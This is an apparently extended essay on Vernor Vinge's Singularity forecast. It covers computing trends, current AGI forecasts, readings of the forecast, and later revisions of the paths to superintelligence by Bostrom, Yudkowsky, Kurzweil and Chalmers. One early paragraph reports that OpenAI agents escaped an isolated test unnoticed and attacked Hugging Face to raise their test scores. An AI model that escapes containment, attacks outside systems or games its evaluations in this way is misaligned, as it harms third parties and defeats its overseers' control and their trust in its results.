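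Growth in the speed of the fastest supercomputers did slow, though later than Vinge's failure case required. The top machine of June 2013, China's Tianhe-2, was about 570,000 times as fast as the leader of June 1993, so the top speed had doubled every 12 or 13 months. The leader of November 2026 is only about 65 times as fast as Tianhe-2, a doubling every 27 months. In the same period, AI companies increased their computing power much faster by buying enormous numbers of chips and calculating at lower precision.

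Vinge expected the decisive event to surprise even the researchers who caused it. In his example, they adjust a few settings and find that a dull program has become a mind. AI researchers have since had surprises of a different kind. According to Telling the Future, a forecaster's newsletter, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test in July 2026 without anyone noticing, and attacked Hugging Face to improve their test scores. OpenAI was surprised by what its agents did and by how badly it had contained them. Simple programs also surprise engineers, so this sign would have appeared whether or not a Singularity was coming.

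### Stent's golden age and the Age of Failed Dreams

Vinge also tried to imagine what people would see if the Singularity were not coming. In the golden-age scenario he described in 1993, hardware stops improving and no machine ever "wakes up." People still have very powerful machines, which they use for excellent signal processing, such as sound and pictures so smooth that they no longer seem digital.

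Vinge compared this world to the end of progress that Gunther Stent had predicted. Stent thought progress would end because of its own success, as the sciences and arts ran out of fundamental things to discover and people raised in comfort lost the drive to look for them. In Vinge's scenario, progress ends because engineers are unable to continue it, even though they still want to.

In his 2007 talk to the Long Now Foundation, Vinge returned to the idea that software problems would prevent the Singularity. In this scenario, attempts to use more powerful hardware fail more and more spectacularly. One bug in a fully automatic air-traffic system might send a dozen aircraft to the same point. Customers then stop paying for faster computers that nobody can use properly, so manufacturers slow down even though physics would allow better chips. Data storage, with its simple and regular structure,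 is among the last things to stop improving. Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and pictured elderly nerds in retirement homes in 2040, asking where the Singularity was.

One consolation of slower progress would be that people might catch up on insights they had missed. Vinge quoted "Edelson's Law", which holds that the number of important insights people fail to make grows exponentially, because knowledge accumulates faster than anyone can study it. By 2007, however, he had less faith in a golden age. He thought it more likely that disasters would repeatedly devastate civilisation and it would recover each time, a future he called the Wheel of Time. He most feared a return to the nuclear stand-off of 1970 to 1990, and he recommended self-sufficient settlements in space as the best protection.

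Other people shared his doubts about software. In *One Half a Manifesto*, published by Edge, the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier saw no evidence that hardware was improving fast enough under Moore's Law to make up for the problems of software without further "intellectual achievements". Deep learning was arguably such an achievement. Since it became practical, events have gone the opposite way from those in Vinge's talk. Software trained on examples made good use of powerful chips, customers wanted more chips than manufacturers could supply, and AI now writes much of the code at AI companies.

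A weaker version of the Stent case is harder to dismiss. In a 2004 talk, according to a summary that Paton reproduces, the novelist Bruce Sterling said that Vinge's phrase about a glut of technical riches "never properly absorbed" sounded like a great description of the present. The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*, argues that progress has been easy in computing and hard in the physical world, and that AI has not changed this. The growth figures up to 2024 support his argument. But Vinge's failure case requires machines to stop becoming more intelligent, which has not happened.

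### Current forecasts

Today's forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's estimate in July 2026 was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The first requires a single system that can, among other things, pass a conversation test, do well on a school mathematics exam and play an old video game. The second also requires the system to pass a longer conversation test and assemble a complicated model car. Neither requires a system to be better than the best people at anything, so one could meet both definitions without being superhuman in Vinge's sense.

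In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI more strictly, as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for a group of forecasters with excellent past records. But the institute said recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

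Changing the wording of a question can move the forecast date by decades, even within one survey. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers and assigned them at random to different versions of the question. One group was asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and its combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. Another group was asked about the automation of every occupation, which ought to follow soon afterwards, but its answers gave a 50% chance only by 2116. A survey just a year earlier had put the first date at 2060, so the experts' forecasts had moved closer, unlike the ones Platt complained about.

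The people closest to AI development usually expect it sooner, and some of them have a commercial interest in saying so. According to The Decoder, Jack Clark of Anthropic said in May 2026 that there was a roughly 60% chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. This is close to Good's test for an ultraintelligent machine. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a model instead of a poll, and an early milestone in the model is an AI that can do all the coding at a leading AI company. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Like Vinge, they assume a trend will continue, but their trend measures what AI can do, so they do not have to guess how long software will lag behind hardware.

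The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known popular forecaster of the Singularity, expects a longer gap between human-level AI and the Singularity than Vinge did. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he expects AI to match everything people can do by 2029, and the Singularity, when people multiply their intelligence by merging with machines, by 2045. In 2010 he rated his own predictions as 86% accurate, though some independent estimates were much lower.

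### Three readings of the forecast

Whether Vinge was right depends on how much his event requires.

| Reading | What must exist | December 2026 | Needed by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | A system better than nearly all people at many kinds of hard problem with checkable answers | Met | Nothing more |
| Middle | A system better than leading experts at nearly all intellectual work, including long research projects without supervision | Not met | Reliable work over months, which experts in many fields accept |
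| Strict | A being that surpasses people in every intellectual and creative respect, after which existing models of the future fail | Not met | The middle standard, followed quickly by changes that those models cannot handle |

The loose reading can make Vinge's forecast wrong by placing the event before 2005. If one superhuman skill is enough, the event had happened by 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. If a company counts as a superhuman mind, it happened centuries ago. The systems of 2026 are much stronger candidates than Deep Blue because the same model can solve research-level mathematics and write complicated software. In September OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The case for these systems would be stronger if mathematicians accepted the proof. But Vinge expected superhuman minds to take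 over the work of progress, and the loose reading can be met while people are still in charge of it.

The middle reading is closest to the 1993 argument, in which greater-than-human minds advance research faster than people can. Present systems do not meet it because people still choose the problems, judge the results and intervene to complete many of the longer tasks. To meet it by 2030, AI would have to carry out months-long projects in software, laboratory science and other fields, and outside experts would have to accept the results as at least equal to their own. A good practical test is whether a research group could remove its human scientists without slowing down. Given the trend in task length, this is possible within four years, but forecasts that extend to 2032 or 2050 are not unreasonable either. Vinge said he would be surprised by a date after 2030, but such a date should surprise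 few people who have looked at the evidence of 2026.

On the strict reading, the Singularity will probably not arrive by 2030 unless the takeoff is very fast. Even if a system met the middle standard in 2029, people would need time to build factories, run clinical trials and change laws before the wider world became unrecognisable. A slow change would also have no obvious date. In *Peri-Singular*, the writer Mark Pesce (2026) recalls that Vinge called him a "Gradualist" for expecting a long run-up. Pesce now describes the present as a gradient that ends in being "utterly overwhelmed". The strict reading could be checked by comparing the forecasts that economists and planners make in 2028 with what has happened by the end of 2030. If those forecasts are about as accurate as usual, the models behind them still work, and the Singularity in this sense has not arrived.

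## How later writers revised the list and used the essay

Vinge kept his predicted dates for 25 years but changed his list of paths several times. The changes matter because he treated the number of paths as a reason to expect the Singularity, and later writers repeated that argument with their own lists.

### Vinge's revisions

In a September 1998 post, which Finney and colleagues reprint, Vinge ranked the possible mechanisms in the order he would bet on them, and the ranking already differed from his 1993 list. He put Digital Gaia, his later name for a dense network of small processors, ahead of intelligence amplification (IA) and Metaman. Fifth place holds only a row of dots. Vinge still considered stand-alone AI and biology possible, but he ranked neither.

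The post also cleared up a misunderstanding about uploading a brain to a computer, or whole brain emulation. Hanson had declined to discuss Bostrom's upload scenario because he thought Vinge had disowned it. Vinge replied that he had not meant to dismiss it. He thought uploading had "a special virtue" because it avoids most people's reasons for thinking a humanlike machine impossible.

Vinge's next full list appeared in *Signs of the singularity*, in the June 2008 issue of *IEEE Spectrum*. Its five scenarios were AI, IA, Biomedical, Internet and Digital Gaia, and Vinge expected the Singularity to come from some combination of them. He thought the biomedical scenario had much in common with IA, except that computers would help only indirectly, by analysing biological data. He also suggested that drugs for athletes might be a small problem compared with drugs for the intellect.

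Two years later, Vinge gave AI researchers a list of four paths. He kept AI, IA, networks and Digital Gaia, which he now called a "clearcut, credible path", and left out biology. He did not explain the omission, but he remarked while discussing IA that "biological life doesn't have legs". He also complained that enthusiasts had spent twenty years on people-centred possibilities, such as IA, uploads and virtual reality, which were only part of what was coming.

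Vinge then asked what would happen if most of the paths succeeded. He thought a great variety of new minds might emerge, unless the first to arrive blocked the others. He counted slightly enhanced humans among the first, since they would be present early enough to influence events. He also thought later minds might keep ordinary people around, because disasters can happen to any being and humans could serve as an "all-purpose backup". This was his answer to the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had warned in 2000 that the future might not need people.

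### Bostrom's list

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) became the best-known later book on how superhuman intelligence might arise. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, he saw five plausible routes: AI, whole brain emulation, biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations.

| Path | Vinge, 1993 | Vinge, 1998 | Vinge, 2008 | Vinge, 2010 | Bostrom, 2014 |
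|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone AI | Listed | Unranked | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Whole brain emulation | Not listed | Discussed, unranked | Not listed | Mentioned, not listed | Listed |
| Links between people and computers | Listed | Tied third | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Networks of people and computers | Listed | Tied third | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Digital Gaia | Mentioned, not listed | First | Listed | Listed | Not listed |
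| Biology | Listed | Unranked | Listed | Not listed | Listed |

Four of Bostrom's five headings match Vinge's 1993 list. Bostrom knew the essay, since he had commented on it in 1998, and his book cites it for the idea that the Internet might become a single superhuman mind. The rest of the overlap may not be borrowed, since anyone who asks how intelligence could increase will probably think of better machines, better brains, links between them and larger groups.

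Bostrom did not think the Internet would become intelligent by accident. He found it more plausible that engineers would improve search, software agents and the rules for communication between programs until a unified intelligence became possible. But he observed that this version merges with the AI path. That may explain why he gave Digital Gaia no heading of its own.

### Why emulation entered the list

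To emulate a brain, technicians would first preserve it, cut it into very thin slices and scan them with microscopes. Software would then trace the neurons and their connections through the images, and combine the resulting map with models of how each type of neuron behaves. Finally, a powerful computer would run the combined model.

Emulation would not require anyone to know how the brain produces intelligence, just as someone can copy a book in a language they cannot read, so it avoids the software problem that worried Vinge most. By 2014 there was also a literature on emulation, including Hanson's 1994 essay on what would happen if uploads came first and a 2008 technical roadmap by Bostrom and Anders Sandberg.

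In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom wrote that emulation needed very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough. He expected early attempts to produce a distorted, roughly human mind before anyone could copy a person faithfully. He also thought the research would probably help engineers build brain-inspired AI even sooner, so work on emulation could end up advancing the first path.

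Progress since then shows how much work remains. In 2024 researchers published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, and a simple simulation based on it correctly predicted some of the neurons involved in feeding. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, or about 600,000 times as many. A map also leaves out a lot. Biologists published the wiring of a worm with only 302 neurons in 1986, but no simulation yet reproduces everything the worm does.

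Even a perfect emulation would start at the level of the person copied, and running it faster would give only weak superhumanity. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) that engineers can usually improve a program they have written, but making an already accurate emulation more accurate does not make it more intelligent. He thought emulation might still speed up progress, because researchers could experiment on emulated brains or run large teams of them.

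### How Bostrom ranked the paths

Bostrom thought AI was the path most likely to reach superintelligence first, though he was far from certain. He ruled out emulation within the next fifteen years or so because several of the necessary technologies did not yet exist. AI might in principle need only the right idea and existing computers, so its arrival was harder to predict and could come as a surprise.

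He expected biological enhancement to work, especially through repeated embryo selection, but thought its limits were much lower than those of machine intelligence. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, whereas an ordinary processor in 2014 ran at two billion cycles a second. Signals travel along nerves at up to 120 metres a second, compared with 300 million for light. A computer can also be as big as a warehouse, while a brain has to fit inside a skull. An intelligent computer would therefore have more room to improve than a brain, although speed and size alone do not make a computer intelligent.

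According to *SRG 4*, a discussion of the chapter, Bostrom expected little from brain-computer interfaces in healthy people, because surgery carries risks and a computer outside the head offers most of the benefits. The eyes already take in information far faster than a person can make sense of it. Zheng and Meister's later estimate of ten bits per second for human behaviour supports his view. Bostrom took networks and organisations more seriously as a source of gradual improvement, but did not expect them to match what machines could eventually do.

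He also argued that different paths could lead to the same outcome. Enhancing human intelligence through biology would bring superhuman machines closer, because more intelligent people would do better computer science. He still called this perhaps the most attractive route, because he preferred that more competent people manage the change, even if it came somewhat sooner.

### When several paths are better than one

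By 2010 Vinge considered the number of paths one of the strongest arguments for the Singularity. He noted that hundreds of thousands of researchers were working on these paths, many without knowing they were part of the project. Bostrom agreed that several routes make arrival more likely, because if one is blocked, people can still make progress on another.

Having several paths makes it more likely that at least one succeeds, but how much more likely depends on whether the paths fail for separate reasons. Suppose each of four paths has a 30% chance of success. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.7⁴, or about 24%, leaving a 76% chance that at least one succeeds.

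Now suppose that all four paths need computer hardware to keep improving, that the chance of this is 50%, and that if it happens, each path has an independent 60% chance of success. Each path still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁴), or about 49%. If the paths could only succeed or fail together, that chance would be 30%, the same as for a single path.

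Vinge's paths lie somewhere between these cases. A world war or an effective ban could stop all of them. Unmanageable software would stop AI and Digital Gaia, but would hinder emulation less and embryo selection hardly at all. When Rodney Brooks suggested that the brain might not work by computation, Vinge conceded in his 2008 article that this might be fatal to some of the work, but pointed out that other research did not depend on it. The argument from several paths is strongest against objections like this, which apply to only one or two of them.

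It is much weaker as support for a date. Embryo selection can't produce adult researchers by 2030, and emulation is very unlikely to be ready, so neither adds much to the chance of meeting Vinge's deadline. It would also be a mistake to count the same advance twice. If a person with an implant becomes superhuman only because the implant connects to a superhuman AI, the third path has succeeded because the first one did.

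Hanson had a different complaint in 1998. John Clark, another participant in the email discussion, had defended the Singularity by listing AI, nanotechnology and perhaps quantum computers, and adding that "you only need one path to go somewhere." Hanson replied that such discussions turned into lists of possibilities, none of which received enough criticism for anyone to learn much. A long list can make a conclusion look well supported even when every item on it is weak. Estimating each path's chances separately before combining them would avoid this problem, but Vinge never did that.

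### Yudkowsky's three schools

Yudkowsky was 19 when he joined the 1998 discussion, and much more confident than Vinge. He wrote that he could create a superhuman machine within five years, given a computer as powerful as the brain and an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He expected the Singularity to follow between an hour and a year later. When asked why he believed it would happen, he answered that he thought he could do it. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, which took its name from Vinge's term and later became MIRI. The institute began by trying to create such a machine, then turned to making one safe.

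In a 1998 message, Yudkowsky parodied the Bible by having the Singularity reveal itself to each participant in the language of his profession. The mathematician Vinge sees a self-referential problem that breaks existing models, and the economist Hanson sees rapid but knowable growth. Yudkowsky (2007) made the same point seriously, dividing the discussion into three schools, each with a core claim and a strong claim.

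| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will change faster than the past did | Progress follows smooth curves that give fairly precise dates | Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Minds greater than human will make a future different in kind | Nobody less intelligent can predict anything about it | Vinge |
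| Intelligence explosion | More intelligent minds can make themselves more intelligent still | Each improvement sets off more than one other of similar size, until physical limits intervene | Good and Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who extends Moore's Law to 2099, for example, assumes that superhuman minds will neither change the rate of progress nor make it unpredictable. Yudkowsky was annoyed by writers who mixed the schools together, and even more by those who dismissed all of them as a religion for computer enthusiasts.

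Yudkowsky's division sorts claims better than it sorts people. Vinge's 1993 essay contains all three claims. It opens with accelerating progress, quotes Good on the intelligence explosion and then argues that prediction will fail. Vinge is also the only advocate Yudkowsky lists for the strong version of the event horizon, and he had stopped defending it by 1998.

### What Kurzweil and Chalmers took

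Kurzweil discussed Vinge in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) but defined the Singularity differently, as a future period of technological change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. For Vinge, a machine more intelligent than any person would bring on the Singularity. Kurzweil instead dates it to 2045, when he expects artificial intelligence to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence was in 2005. His meaning is closer to the one in von Neumann and Ulam's conversation about accelerating progress than to Vinge's.

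He also uses smooth curves to predict the dates of events that Vinge thought would make such curves useless. He treats most of Vinge's paths as parts of a single process, in which people add machines to their brains until the machine part does nearly all the thinking. This has caused much of the confusion over whether the Singularity is "near", since some people may use the word for a particular machine and others for a whole period of history.

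Chalmers brought the idea to academic philosophers. He credits Vinge with the term but takes Good's intelligence explosion as its core meaning, and his argument does not depend on the future being unpredictable. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he recalls first seeing the word on Yudkowsky's website in 1997. He had thought about an intelligence explosion as a student some years earlier and felt he had invented the idea, but admits he probably picked it up from others, including Moravec. Similar ideas are therefore poor evidence that one writer borrowed from another.

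Chalmers's argument has three premises. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person. Soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than anyone. Soon after that there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. Each premise assumes that no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way. These qualifications make his conclusion much safer than Vinge's forecast. Chalmers would have been surprised by human-level AI before 2040.

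The third premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He describes how it might fail: a 10% gain in intelligence could lead to a 5% gain, then a 2.5% gain, and so on. Intelligence would keep increasing forever but never rise more than about 21% above its starting level.

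Chalmers also showed how to state the argument without assuming that intelligence is one measurable thing. It needs only an ability that improves itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and another that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, so that rapid growth in the first produces growth in the second. This improves on Vinge, who never said which abilities his superhuman minds had to have. But critics can question the link, because programs may become excellent at programming without becoming equally good at running a laboratory or a government.

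A journal published 26 responses to the paper. By Chalmers's count, about four fully endorsed the claim that such an explosion was likely, eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven rejected it. Only three of the seven addressed his premises in detail.

### Hard and soft takeoff after Vinge

Vinge used "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" in his 1998 post without defining them. He may have expected his readers to know the terms already, so he may not have invented them. His later definitions did not cover takeoffs lasting between a few hundred hours and a few decades.

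In 2014, Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time between human-level machine intelligence and radical superintelligence. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. His fast and slow categories largely match Vinge's hard and soft ones. Bostrom had taken part in the exchange where Vinge used those words, so he could have borrowed the distinction, but this doesn't show that he did.

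Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, changed what the terms measure in "Takeoff speeds" (2018). He defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, far faster than today's normal 3%, so his "slow" takeoff could still transform the world within a decade. Unlike in a fast takeoff, AI would already have large and visible effects before the most rapid change began.

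If AI matched people in January 2029 and was vastly superior by July 2030, the takeoff would take 18 months, much longer than Vinge's hard takeoff and much shorter than his soft one. Bostrom would call it moderate, and Christiano would have to look at economic growth before classifying it. Two people can therefore expect the same events but disagree about whether to expect a "slow" takeoff.

### Why the debate narrowed to AI

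In 2008, people interested in the Singularity still disagreed about where it would come from. In Zorpette and Horgan's special report, Horgan wrote that most versions involved improving the brain with machines. Brooks expected people to merge with their robots before a stand-alone superhuman mind appeared, and the investor Esther Dyson said the singularity that interested her would "come from biology rather than machines".

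Bostrom's 2014 article for The Conversation also describes five ways forward, but four of them are ways to build a machine: borrowing principles from the brain, working from pure mathematics, using enormous computing power, and emulating the brain. The fifth is to enhance people first so that they can manage the machines better. The article does not mention brain-computer interfaces and mentions organisations only in passing.

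Part of the reason was that Chalmers, like Bostrom, thought a system with a biological core would eventually fall behind one without it, so brain enhancement could be at most the first stage of an explosion. Deep learning then improved year after year, while the best implants still communicate more slowly than a typist and embryo selection offers a few IQ points. Much of the work on the other paths also came to depend on AI, including chess teams, chatbots and networks of agents.

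Safety researchers had a further reason to concentrate on machines. An enhanced person starts with human motives, but a machine might have almost any goal, so someone has to work out how to give it acceptable ones. But *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of Bostrom's later chapters, raises the objection that people are often not very nice, so a copied brain may not be a good model. It also notes that if emulations came first, people might face a second transition when AI arrived, though it would probably be less explosive because emulations would already be numerous and fast.

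The other paths still had supporters in 2025 and 2026. Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed the state of brain emulation, and Tomašev and colleagues made the case for networks of AI agents, a version of the second path without most of the people. Neuralink is still working on a faster link between people and machines. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil still expected people to connect their brains to computers in the 2030s.

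Supporters of the biological path, including Yudkowsky, now mostly argue that it would be safer, not that it will come first. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, promotes genetic methods for a similar reason through the Berkeley Genomics Project. The EA Forum essay *Biological superintelligence* proposes using AI below human level to speed up biological research, which might work if AI improves slowly and smoothly enough. But the same AI would also speed up AI research, leaving biologists less time.
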